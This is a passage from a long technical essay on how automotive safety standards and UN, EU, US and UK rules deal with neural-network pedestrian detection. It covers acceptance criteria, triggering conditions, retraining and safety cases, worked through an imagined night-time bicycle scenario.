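Clause 8 of ISO 21448 groups the measures for modifying the function under system modification, functional restriction, handing over authority and dealing with misuse. Handing over authority doesn't help in a car without a driver. The team could limit the speed at night to 35 km/h, which cuts the stopping distance to just under 18 metres, retrain the network or add a lidar. With the camera alone, the weakness is what ISO 21448 calls a single-point functional insufficiency, because it leads directly to the hazardous behaviour. If the car also brakes for whatever the lidar reports, harm requires a weakness in the lidar channel at the same moment, which makes the insufficiency a multiple-point one. The team chooses the speed limit and retraining, updates the specification and repeats the analysis.

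Under Clauses 9 and 10, engineers plan tests for the known scenarios, then check sensing, planning and actuation separately before checking the complete vehicle. On a test track, for example, they pull a dummy with a bicycle across the road and vary the dummy's clothing, speed and distance from the nearest lamp.

**Search for unknown scenarios (Clause 11).** Cars with safety drivers repeatedly drive the intended streets at night, without anyone choosing the situations they meet. Simulations add random combinations of light, people and objects. If a car meets someone dragging a handcart and the network misses them, the scenario moves from Area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to Area 2 (known and hazardous), and the team returns to Clause 8 to modify the system.

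Under Clause 12, the team gathers the results, judges whether the remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios meets the acceptance criterion, and recommends for or against release.

**Monitor in use (Clause 13).** Two years later the town installs dimmer street lamps, and cargo bicycles become popular. Abrecht and colleagues read Clause 13 as requiring the manufacturer to monitor the fleet, both to check its estimate of the risk and to notice new risks as the surroundings change. If the manufacturer finds more late braking at night, the cycle starts again.

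### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

The acceptance criterion is a statement about risk, and test results do not directly show whether it is met. ISO 21448 therefore adds the validation target, a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". If the criterion is one accident per X kilometres, a validation target might be an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour. For a parking function, it might be one hazardous event of a certain severity in a given number of manoeuvres. One criterion may need several targets, which depend on the market and the situations in which the vehicle will operate.

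In the bicycle case, the company might accept at most one collision with a pedestrian at night per 10 million kilometres. Its targets could include a maximum number of late detections in the track tests and a distance the car must drive at night without a dangerous miss. That distance has to exceed 10 million kilometres if driving is the only evidence for the criterion. If collisions occur at random, a car with twice the permitted rate would still have about a one-in-seven chance (e⁻² ≈ 0.14) of driving 10 million kilometres without one.

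Besides a rate, ISO 21448 allows a criterion based on keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, or on comparison with something drivers already cope with. For example, a lane-keeping system that intervenes by mistake may push the car sideways about as hard as a gust of wind. This comparison works for assistance systems because the driver corrects the disturbance. No such comparison exists for a driverless car that misses a pedestrian, so the manufacturer needs either a rate or a comparison with human drivers.

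### What a network's insufficiency looks like

ISO's examples of a performance insufficiency are limited computing performance, a sensor's limited range and limited actuation. None of them describes a network that has learned the wrong thing. Engineers at Bosch filled this gap with a catalogue of "safety concerns", the underlying reasons why a network has a functional insufficiency. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) lists nine, which Abrecht and colleagues later refined into fourteen. The catalogue starts from causes because the same missed detection can have several, each with its own remedy. If the network misses a person with a bicycle because of sensor noise, training it on more pictures of bicycles may not help.

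Three of the concerns come from the open world. Nobody can describe the operational design domain down to the pixel, the collected data never cover all of it, and the world changes after training. In our imaginary town, winter coats, new cargo bicycles and ageing cameras all make the images drift away from the training images. Rare situations are the hardest part because, although each is unlikely, together they can be too frequent to ignore, and a rare event with severe consequences may matter as much as a frequent mild one.

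A second group of problems comes from the data. The training set may show far more people walking than people pushing things, or come from a different camera than the one in the car. The test images may also be too similar to the training images. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so if one is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the test partly measures memory. Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes, avoids this by using each city in only one of the sets.

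Poor labels harm both training and testing. Suppose labellers overlook a dark figure behind a bicycle in a night image. The network then learns to treat such a figure as background. If it misses a similar figure in the test set, and the labellers overlooked that one too, the test counts the miss as correct. More test images labelled in the same way would not reveal the error.

Other concerns lie in the network itself. It is hard to understand, choices made while building it can have side effects, and it is brittle, meaning that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. Abrecht and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers pasted a guitar over a picture of a monkey, and the network then reported a person. On the road, brittleness can make a detection flicker on and off from frame to frame, which makes the object harder to track.

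The network's confidence is unreliable for a reason that a little arithmetic makes clear. A classifier computes a score z for each class and often turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 with the softmax formula,

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "background" give the pedestrian 67%. The percentages always add up to 100%, even for an object that belongs to none of the classes. Many networks also use the units described earlier, which output either zero or their weighted sum. Far from the training data, the scores of such a network can keep growing in proportion to the input. If all three scores grow fivefold, to 10, 5 and 0, the confidence rises to over 99% without any new evidence about the object. Willers and colleagues cite a proof that the confidence can come arbitrarily close to 100% in this way.

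Engineers can partly measure how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. They group its predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct. If a group averages 90% confidence and 70% of its predictions are correct, its calibration error is 20 percentage points. Willers and colleagues point out that the result depends on the number of groups. A correction fitted to familiar images also loses accuracy on unfamiliar ones. A car that slows down only when the network reports low confidence may therefore keep its speed in the situations that need caution most.

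The last group of concerns is about evaluation. The usual measures treat all errors alike. Willers and colleagues point out that, for a car travelling at 30 km/h, missing a pedestrian 500 metres ahead makes no difference to safety but lowers the score as much as missing one directly in front of it. An average score can also look too good when most test images show large, fully visible people. Abrecht and colleagues make a similar point about training, where the standard loss function does not reflect that confusing a person with the road is more dangerous than confusing a bus with a truck.

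The catalogue gives safety teams a useful checklist for Clause 7 and uses the same terms as the standard. It is based on discussions among specialists rather than a count of failures, so it does not show which concerns cause the most harm. It covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples and process each input independently, while some newer perception networks carry information from frame to frame. It also gives no criterion for deciding when engineers have dealt with a concern sufficiently, which Willers and colleagues call an open question.

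### Triggering conditions in a learned function

The other steps in ISO 21448 depend on Clause 7, which gives the least guidance for neural networks. Its analysis of triggering conditions has sub-clauses on planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and misuse, but none on learned functions. The sub-clauses on planning and on sensors and actuators together take up little more than a page.

An engineer can use physics to predict when a camera will struggle, such as when there is too little light or when the low sun saturates its pixels. Engineers can't similarly work out from a network's millions of parameters which scenes it will get wrong. Willers and colleagues explain that people break a difficult scene down into lighting, objects and behaviour, while a network responds to correlations among pixel values. A scene that looks easy to a person may be hard for the network. This also limits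 fault trees and other common safety engineering tools, which need a known link between cause and effect.

In practice, engineers reverse this order by running the network on many images, collecting its failures and then looking for what the failures have in common. Willers and colleagues recommend attaching information to every image, such as the weather and the type of object, so that software can find the pattern. They also suggest search-based testing, in which a program steers the tests towards inputs that the network handles poorly.

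Both methods help, but someone has to choose the attributes first. If the labels record darkness but not whether a person is pushing something, the misses in the bicycle case look like scattered errors among thousands of night images. Simulation has the further problem that its images can look realistic to a person but differ, pixel by pixel, from those of a real camera. A safety case can therefore list the triggering conditions the team found and how it found them, but it can't claim that the list is complete.

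### An area without a size and a criterion without a number

Clause 11, which is about two pages long in the 2022 edition, requires the manufacturer to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. The annexes add guidance on choosing and sampling scenarios and on reducing testing, but there is no agreed measure of how large Area 3 still is.

The number of scenarios depends on how finely a team describes them. "A person pushes a bicycle across a street at night" may be one scenario, or a hundred if the description includes the clothing, the lamps and the bags on the handlebars. The car may brake in 95 of those. A team that uses the coarse description may call the whole scenario known and safe after a few successful tests, and unknowingly leave the other five in Area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios. Finer descriptions help until the possible combinations become, according to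 Abrecht and colleagues, practically infinite.

Random driving measures risk without needing a list of scenarios. Willers and colleagues think that engineers can find truly unpredictable problems only "by chance", through field tests on randomly collected data. They add that testing the whole problem space by brute force is infeasible, so driving has to be combined with other methods. Showing that the accident rate is low would also require driving enormous distances.

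ISO 21448 does not set a number for its acceptance criterion. ISO could have supplied one, as it did in ISO 26262 for random hardware failures. However, a single rate would hardly suit both a parking aid and a driverless taxi, and the risk that society accepts varies between places and over time. SAE's *The Path to Safe Machine Learning for Automotive Applications* (2023) describes the acceptable level of remaining risk as hard to define for functions that use machine learning, and harder still because they rely on training data.

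Two manufacturers can therefore both follow ISO 21448 with acceptance criteria that differ by a factor of ten. An assessor can check that each company has a criterion, has justified it and has tested against it. The company, a regulator or a court still has to judge whether the criterion is strict enough.

### The guidance on training data

The 2019 specification had a two-page annex on off-line training, which the developer completes before installing the network in the vehicle. Only the specification's statements of objectives were binding (ISO, 2019), so a company could claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it had achieved them.

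The guidance has since grown, and the draft that ISO (2021) circulated for comment has a six-page section called "Implications for machine learning", compared with ten pages on rules of driving behaviour. The section is in Annex D, which is informative, so companies don't have to follow it. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists the section among three automotive documents on AI, and it was the only one of the three that ISO had published by March 2023.

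According to *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025), the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 requires developers to look for insufficiencies in the specification of machine learning and in the measurement data, and part D.2.5 describes an analysis of the training process. Schmitt and colleagues, who work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, object that ISO 21448 and related standards name the analyses without prescribing techniques for carrying them out.

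Schmitt and colleagues propose borrowing a method from manufacturing, process failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each step of a production process could go wrong. They divide the making of a neural network into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the road, and list failures and remedies for each. A team rates every failure for its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the ratings.

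In the bicycle case, one possible failure is that a data request takes so long that the images come from the wrong season. If, for example, the team rated this failure 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 6 for detection, the product would be 270, and the team would address it before a failure that scores 60. The paper suggests stating the season and time of day in the request. This kind of analysis makes careless data collection less likely and gives an assessor something to inspect. However, the scores are the team's own estimates, and a process with low scores throughout can still produce a network that misses people.

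### How a fix can undo earlier results

The cycle in ISO 21448 works well when a modification has a limited effect. Lowering the speed limit at night does not affect daytime scenarios, so they stay in Area 1. The effects of retraining are not limited in this way, as the electric scooter example showed.

After training on 20,000 more night images of people pushing bicycles, the network may detect them from 35 metres but also begin to report people beside parked bicycles when no one is there. Abrecht and colleagues warn that adding data for under-represented cases may affect performance on other cases, and that tests can miss these side effects. A scenario is in Area 1 (known and not hazardous) only for a particular version of the network, so retraining in a sense makes known scenarios unknown again.

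Engineers can rerun the old tests on stored images and run the new network on everything the cars' cameras have recorded. A planner is harder to test this way because other road users would have reacted differently to a different manoeuvre.

Even for perception, recordings have two limits. First, most have no labels, so comparing the old network with the new one shows where they disagree but not which is right. Second, each time the team keeps the version that does best on the recordings, it fits the network a little more closely to them. Both Bosch papers list this as a concern and call for a final test set that the developers have never seen. Such a set loses its value with use, so the team needs a steady supply of new test data.

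### The case for a general framework

ISO describes the standard as "a general argument framework and guidance", and many of the complaints above are about that generality. The standard has to cover emergency braking, lane keeping and driverless taxis, with or without machine learning. A method prescribed in 2022 for finding the weaknesses of neural networks would probably have been out of date within a few years, but the requirement to find them still applies.

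The logic of ISO 21448 also suits neural networks better than that of ISO 26262, because it requires only a weakness, a condition that activates it and a harmful result, not a fault or a complete specification. Abrecht and colleagues call their catalogue well aligned with the standard "by design". They also observe that unknown scenarios are a problem for any automated driving system, not only those that use networks. A hand-written program for detecting pedestrians would also have an Area 3 of unknown hazardous scenarios, probably a larger one.

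ISO 21448 covers AI algorithms and names machine learning in its introduction, so some critics overstate its neglect of the subject. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) states that the standard does not explicitly mention deep neural networks, which may be true of the exact term. The paper's comparison lists a network's poor generalisation, implausible outputs and lack of robustness as covered by the standard. It does not list efficiency, the risk that a network is too slow for the car's computer, as covered.

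The defence of ISO 21448 is convincing for the framework but weaker for the safety cases built on it. Bosch's catalogue fits the standard because its creators designed it to, which shows that the standard can accommodate a network's weaknesses. Engineers still had to supply their own list of weaknesses, methods for finding them and thresholds. An assessor who reads that a perception network was developed in accordance with ISO 21448 therefore knows which questions the company had to answer, but must read the answers to learn how safe the network is.

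### The second edition

The project for a second edition of ISO 21448 began in October 2025. On 3 July 2026 ISO opened the study of a working draft, which the committee's experts are still writing. The third edition of ISO 26262 took two years to get from the start of its project to the ballot now under way. At the same pace, national bodies would vote on a draft of the new ISO 21448 in late 2027, and ISO would publish it around the end of 2028. Until then the 2022 edition applies. BSI lists the British version, *BS ISO 21448:2022* (2022), as "Current, Under Review".

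ISO's project page does not state the aims of the revision. The scope published there repeats the 2022 wording and does not mention machine learning. Scope statements rarely go into such detail, so the new edition could still expand the annex on training data or add a method for Clause 7. A numerical acceptance level is less likely, because it would fit poorly in a standard still defined as a general framework.

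## What newer standards and regulations ask for

In December 2024, ISO issued ISO/PAS 8800, a separate document on AI in safety-related vehicle functions, while revisions of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 were still to come. A publicly available specification (PAS) is a provisional document that a committee can agree on faster than a full standard. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the specification tailors or extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system, and ISO 21448 to cover its functional insufficiencies. A company can therefore handle a corrupted weight and a badly learned one in the same process. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted two sets of rules that require a safety case for automated vehicles.

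### From a vehicle requirement to a network requirement

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to other standards. It starts with the safety requirements that this analysis has assigned to the AI system, such as "report any person on the carriageway in time for the car to stop". Clause 9 covers turning these into requirements that engineers can test on a network. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists what goes into this step: functional requirements, safety requirements, a definition of the input space, properties such as robustness, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found in operation.

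The input space is the range of inputs the network must handle. An operational design domain may read "lit town streets at night", which doesn't help a tester choose images. An input-space definition for the same streets could give ranges for road brightness, the pedestrian's distance and the share of the body hidden behind parked cars. This partly makes up for the missing specification of a pedestrian, because it sets the conditions in which the network must work without defining what a person looks like. But it covers only the attributes somebody thought to include, so a pedestrian in a large rain cape can still fall outside it.

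Clause 9 also covers limits on output insufficiencies and the design of metrics and thresholds. For the car in the bicycle case, such a limit might allow the detector to lose a person between 20 and 40 metres away for more than half a second in at most one encounter in 100,000. The standard describes how to derive the limit but doesn't specify the figures.

The longest clause in the main text of ISO/PAS 8800, about 16 pages, covers data. It follows a data set through requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, and adds a safety analysis of the data set. Abbaspour and colleagues emphasise the two-way link between each safety requirement and the data requirements behind it. In the bicycle case, the requirement to detect the person at 30 metres would lead to a requirement for a certain number of such night images. If somebody later deletes those images because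 they are blurred, the link can be used to trace which safety requirement has lost its support. The section on machine learning in ISO 21448 is in an informative annex, whereas a company that claims conformity with ISO/PAS 8800 must address the requirements in this clause.

Two annexes address the problems with Part 6 of ISO 26262. Annex C is a gap analysis of about seven pages. In the draft that ISO circulated in August 2024, it adapts Part 6, and Part 4 on the system level, to machine learning. Annex F discusses what counts as a software unit inside a neural network, which a company must decide before it can apply any unit-level technique. With these annexes, an industry committee has repeated, with more authority, the analysis that Salay and colleagues began in 2017.

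Clause 14 covers the period after release, including retraining, revalidation and reapproval. Abbaspour and colleagues read it as requiring approval of every modified AI system before it returns to the road. On that reading, a company can no longer argue that a retrained network is a minor update covered by the old safety case. The company still has to work out how many of the old tests to repeat.

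### A worked example and its numbers

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm take this approach for one function, hands-off driving on motorways, in which the driver stays responsible. Low-level perception software, which does the first processing of sensor data, decides whether the car is on a motorway and can offer the feature. In their scenario, the software mistakes a similar-looking road beside the motorway for the motorway itself. The driver accepts the offer and lets go of the wheel, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

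The paper rates the hazard S2, E2 and C2 under ISO 26262. These ratings add up to six, so the hazard gets no ASIL and requires only ordinary quality management. Under ISO 21448, the company still has to assess the remaining risk because severity and controllability are both above zero. The example supports the paper's main point that a component without an ASIL can still be dangerous because of what it has learned.

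The researchers derive nine specific requirements from one general one, to use "diverse sensing procedures" to keep the car within its operational design domain. For example, the software must combine GPS, camera and radar, and lose less than 1% of its accuracy when GPS is off by five metres. It must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If its confidence falls below 0.80, it must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds. If the car's estimated position drifts more than three metres against the map in 30 seconds, the car must alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less.

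The paper calls this a proof of concept, and its numbers are not yet consistent. The software computes its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each of these counts as a classification, 99% accuracy allows 1,800 errors in ten hours, but the same requirement also limits false classifications to one in that time. The paper then suggests a limit of 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre for the whole function. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, or 10⁻³ per kilometre. The function therefore meets its limit only if at most one false classification in a thousand leads to an undesired event, and the paper gives no argument for that factor. Slowing to 10 km/h on a motorway would also create a new hazard, which an analysis of the whole vehicle ought to identify.

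The proposed method is to test the function, compare the observed risk with the limit, and tighten the thresholds until the risk is within the limit, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This works only if the function has low confidence when it is wrong, which the softmax example showed is not guaranteed for unfamiliar scenes.

### Evidence without a pass mark

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no limits of its own because, according to its introduction, AI has so many uses and changes so fast that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk. It focuses instead on principles for an assurance argument that each project writes for itself. Clause 8 covers the structure of this argument, with about a page on categories of evidence and another on the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments.

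Testing can show that a detector fails to meet a quantitative target, such as the limit on lasting misses, but a pass holds only for conditions like those in the test set. A qualitative argument, such as "the training images come from the same camera model as the fleet's", also bears on untested conditions, but nobody can calculate how much risk it removes. A safety case for a pedestrian detector needs both, and the manufacturer decides how much weight to give each.

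ISO helps most with structuring the argument. Annex B gives an example of about 14 pages, and the August 2024 draft contained a pattern for networks trained on labelled examples. The draft also had "assurance claim points", where the author must give extra reasons to trust an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. In the tree for the pedestrian crossing, one would go at the assumption that the test images resemble the streets where the car will drive. An assessor could then challenge that assumption, which many safety cases leave unstated.

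The document's published scope covers the principles of well-understood classes of machine learning but not the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, the technology that matters most for perception. Its coverage of newer techniques is even weaker. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, found the document's suggestions incomplete for language models that control a car.

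### The successor to ISO/PAS 8800

On 10 February 2026, 14 months after publishing the specification, ISO marked it for revision. ISO has dropped a plan to split the document into two provisional parts and on 7 October registered two full International Standards instead, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) on definitions and concepts and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) on general requirements. Part 2 will apply to any AI technology, and later parts are to refine it for particular methods such as machine learning. If the work takes as long as the third edition of ISO 26262, the general parts will appear around the end of 2029, and detailed requirements for networks will come later.

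Two smaller projects began on 2 June 2026. One will apply ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases (ISO, 2026). The other, ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), comes closest to providing a common way to measure perception networks. Both will be technical reports, which provide information but contain no requirements, so even a good metric would have no binding threshold.

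### ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, is a 2025 technical specification that covers the whole automated vehicle. It gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating safety through design, verification, validation and the period after deployment. It applies to driving automation levels 3 and 4. At level 3 a person must take over on request, and at level 4 the system needs no such person within its operational design domain. Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO/PAS 8800 in turn depends on an existing vehicle-level analysis and lists ISO/TS 5083 as one document to use for it. ISO is already drafting a second edition of ISO/TS 5083.

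The American safety organisation UL published UL 4600 in 2020 and its third edition in 2023. The whole standard is about the safety case. It gives long lists of topics for the safety case to address, graded from mandatory to recommended, but doesn't prescribe a test method or a maximum miss rate. An independent assessor checks the case against the lists.

UL 4600's lists contain more about perception than the ISO documents' general clauses do. The standard has separate sections on sensing, perception and machine learning. The developer has to define the system's object categories and argue that it classifies objects well enough, including those that fit no category. The section on machine learning covers the choice of training data, robustness and changes after deployment. In the bicycle case, a team that worked through the perception section honestly would have had to explain what the network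 does with a person who is neither a "pedestrian" nor a "cyclist". The lists collect other people's experience of what goes wrong, so they help with known hazardous scenarios (Area 2 of ISO 21448) but don't include problems that nobody has yet encountered.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. If the case claims that the detector loses a nearby person for half a second at most once in 100,000 encounters, and the fleet records three such losses in 50,000, the company has evidence that the claim is false, even if nobody was hurt. These indicators suit trained networks because their failures are statistical. MISRA, a British body known for its coding rules, has been slower to address automated driving. Its 2019 guidelines covered only the argument under ISO 26262. *Safety assurance argument context for automated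 driving* (2024) extends the work to highly automated vehicles.

### The UN rules

Standards bind a manufacturer only indirectly, whereas the UN rules are meant to become law. The forum adopted two texts because countries follow two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement, under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other members recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to the 1998 agreement, whose members include countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both cover systems from level 3 upwards, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a session record from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, a co-chair of the drafting group explained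 in March that the texts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service.

The safety management system is the manufacturer's set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling changes and learning from incidents over the life of the vehicle, and it has to pass an audit. The safety case covers a single automated driving feature, and the manufacturer supports it with simulation, track tests and drives on public roads. The manufacturer also has to show that the simulation tools are credible. For perception, this includes showing that the simulated images are realistic.

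A manufacturer can apply the benchmark of the competent and careful human driver in several ways, such as comparing crash rates over millions of kilometres or modelling how soon a careful driver would notice and brake in each scenario. These two methods can give opposite results. A car that never speeds or gets distracted may have a better crash rate than careful drivers overall, yet fail to see a person in a rain cape whom almost any careful driver would see. Under the draft wording of UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, no single approach has priority, and manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept.

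Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected to this in February. It considers comparison with a hypothetical driver insufficient "without objective evaluation criteria" that manufacturers can use to certify compliance and authorities can use to check it. It also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent examines them. The UN texts partly address the second concern, because regulators can review the management system, evaluate the safety case and run tests to confirm it, but they leave the first mostly unaddressed.

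After release, the manufacturer must notify the authorities promptly of critical occurrences and report periodically on wider trends. Vehicles must carry a recorder for safety-relevant data. The European Commission has been testing indicators that could warn of danger before anyone is hurt. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects the UN working papers, the Commission applied them to American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time left before a collision scored 0.832.

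Such indicators can miss perception failures. An automated car computes its distance to other road users from its own perception, so if every sensor channel misses a pedestrian, the log contains no near miss. To find such cases, the manufacturer would have to replay the recordings through a stronger detector or have people examine samples. Collision reports don't depend on the network in this way, but they arrive only after someone has been hit.

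The rules are also not yet settled. After the June vote, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected them to take effect in about a month. However, the United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July that they have six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The guidance on interpreting both texts is still a draft. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), but it will add no obligations. In October the United Kingdom gave the drafting group a list of inconsistencies in Regulation No. 185, including requirements with no corresponding assessment.

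### Europe, the United States, Britain and China

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks before an authority approves it. The authority assesses the safety concept, audits the company's safety management and carries out its own tests. Unlike the other documents, the 2022 text gives an indicative acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can justify it. The criterion covers deaths caused by the whole vehicle, so manufacturers still have to work out what it implies for a detector.

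American federal law does not require a safety case. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the road safety agency NHTSA investigates defects once the vehicles are in use. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement starts its own process for adopting the new rules, in whole or in part, and may notify the forum that it cannot do so. In July NHTSA opened a consultation, which runs until 31 July 2027, on new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on the safety case. Crash reporting is mandatory, and in 2026 NHTSA sought to renew that duty for three years with fewer requirements. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include the distance driven, because crash counts alone cannot show whether a system is safe.

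Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same benchmark as the UN. It requires the government to issue safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the full authorisation system into effect in the second half of 2027. According to UNECE, China's delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's corresponding regulation builds on the draft global rules and adds more detailed provisions.

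### What the rules contain on perception networks

None of these laws sets a performance requirement for a perception network. *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the British law firm Shoosmiths, lists real-time perception as part of the driving task that the UN regulation covers. The vehicle must detect and respond to relevant objects and events in normal, critical and failure situations. A regulator can ask how often the detector misses people, but the rules contain no figure to compare the answer with.

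In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults in December 2024, 59% strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to check whether automated vehicles detect people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test would be harder to design than an eye test for drivers. An examiner can assume that a person who reads the chart will also recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat, but a network that passes on a thousand images may fail on the next. A regulator would also need new images for each test and separate results for different distances, light levels and degrees of occlusion.

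UN experts are addressing neural networks more directly than the adopted texts do. In December 2025 CLEPA and OICA, the associations of suppliers and carmakers, asked in *ADS* (2025) for clarification of the draft's statement on the use of AI. In March 2026 China submitted research papers on the uncertainty of object detectors and on measuring SOTIF risk while driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists them among the documents on AI. Papers submitted by countries or industry are not binding.

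In October the Netherlands proposed that authorities regulate AI through an audited management system for data, training, testing and changes. Authorities would then not need test procedures for particular AI products or a new approval for each model update, which would be practical for an operator that retrains its fleet's detector every month. But the proposal would rely even more on process, the approach that left ISO 26262 unable to limit a detector's misses. It is also hard to reconcile with the renewed approval in ISO/PAS 8800, unless the company itself grants that approval.

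Japan raised the issue of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision. Such a system may not produce a list of detected pedestrians, in which case there is no miss rate to limit. Japan noted that this lack of visibility also makes accidents harder to investigate. It proposed identifying the issues first and amending the rules later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group will next meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the agenda includes end-to-end systems and the assessment of SOTIF and of the competent and careful driver.

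### Closed, renamed or handed over

The newer documents deal very unevenly with the gaps in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

| Gap in the older standards | What the newer documents offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 ignores hazards without a malfunction | ISO/PAS 8800 covers faults and insufficiencies; the UN rules judge the whole driving task | Closed |
| Code-based techniques do not fit a network | Adapted techniques and a treatment of software units in ISO/PAS 8800 | Mostly closed, though their power to find errors is unproven |
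| Retraining invalidates earlier evidence | Renewed approval and monitoring in service | Closed as a duty; the retesting remains |
| Nobody can specify "pedestrian" | Input-space definition and data requirements | Renamed |
| No reliable method finds triggering conditions in a learned function | Safety analysis of data sets; UL 4600's lists | Partly closed |
| Unknown scenarios have no measured size | Reports from the fleet | Handed to the manufacturer |
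| No accepted crash rate or miss rate | The careful human driver; an indicative EU figure for deaths | Handed to the manufacturer |

When the input space is defined by ranges of distance and light level, engineers can sample from those ranges and count the results, which they cannot do with the word "pedestrian". They must still judge whether the ranges contain everything that matters, and this is the same judgement that made the original specification incomplete.

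There is a good case for letting manufacturers set their own numerical targets for perception. A car that also brakes for whatever its lidar reports can tolerate more misses from its camera network than a car with cameras alone, so a single legal limit on the miss rate would be too strict for the first and too lax for the second. But the acceptable rate of deaths depends on what the public will accept, not on a car's sensors, so a regulator can set one rate for all manufacturers. The EU has already written down an indicative figure.

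The effect of letting manufacturers choose their own acceptance criteria depends on who reviews the safety case. In Europe, an approval authority examines it before the car is sold and can reject a criterion it finds too lenient. In the United States, a manufacturer can choose its criterion, judge its own evidence and start driving in a state that permits it, without a federal official reviewing either.

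## Turning a limit on crashes into a requirement on the network

A manufacturer that has fixed its acceptance criterion still does not know what to ask of its detector. ISO 21448's own worked example stops before that step. It concerns an emergency brake that may brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, retrace the calculation. Engineers divide the distance M that all vehicles drive in a year by the number A of rear-end collisions in that year,

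B = M / A

and require that the system brake without cause no more than once per B kilometres. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, B would be 2 million kilometres. A statistical model then converts B into a distance for the test cars to drive.

The result is a target for the whole vehicle and doesn't specify how many images the network may get wrong. The pedestrian-crossing argument by Gauerhof and colleagues does limit the detector, to one missed frame in five, but that limit isn't based on a crash rate.

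### Splitting the crash risk by pattern

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) connect a limit on crashes to a requirement on the perception network. Their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), comes from the University of Waterloo and the Japanese supplier Denso. It starts from the probability that, in a randomly chosen frame of driving, the car is crashing because of a misperception. The researchers assume that the rest of the vehicle works as designed.

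They then sort the possible crashes by "hazardous misperception pattern". A pattern combines a driving situation S, in which a particular wrong action would cause a crash, with a set M of misperception sequences that would make the car take that action. In one of their examples the car is waiting to turn left. The dangerous sequences are those in which the network misses an oncoming car, or misjudges its speed, for long enough that the car sets off. For each pattern i,

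P(crash by pattern i) = P(S_i) · P(M_i | S_i) · P(crash | S_i, M_i)

The first factor, exposure, is how often the situation arises. The second, the misperception rate, is the chance that the network produces a dangerous sequence in that situation. The third, the crash rate, is the chance that such a sequence ends in a collision. Only the misperception rate depends directly on the network. Exposure comes from the hazard analysis the company has to do anyway, and engineers can estimate the crash rate by injecting misses into simulated drives and counting the collisions.

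If no two patterns overlap, the risks add up:

P(crash) = P(crash outside all patterns) + Σ_i P(crash by pattern i)

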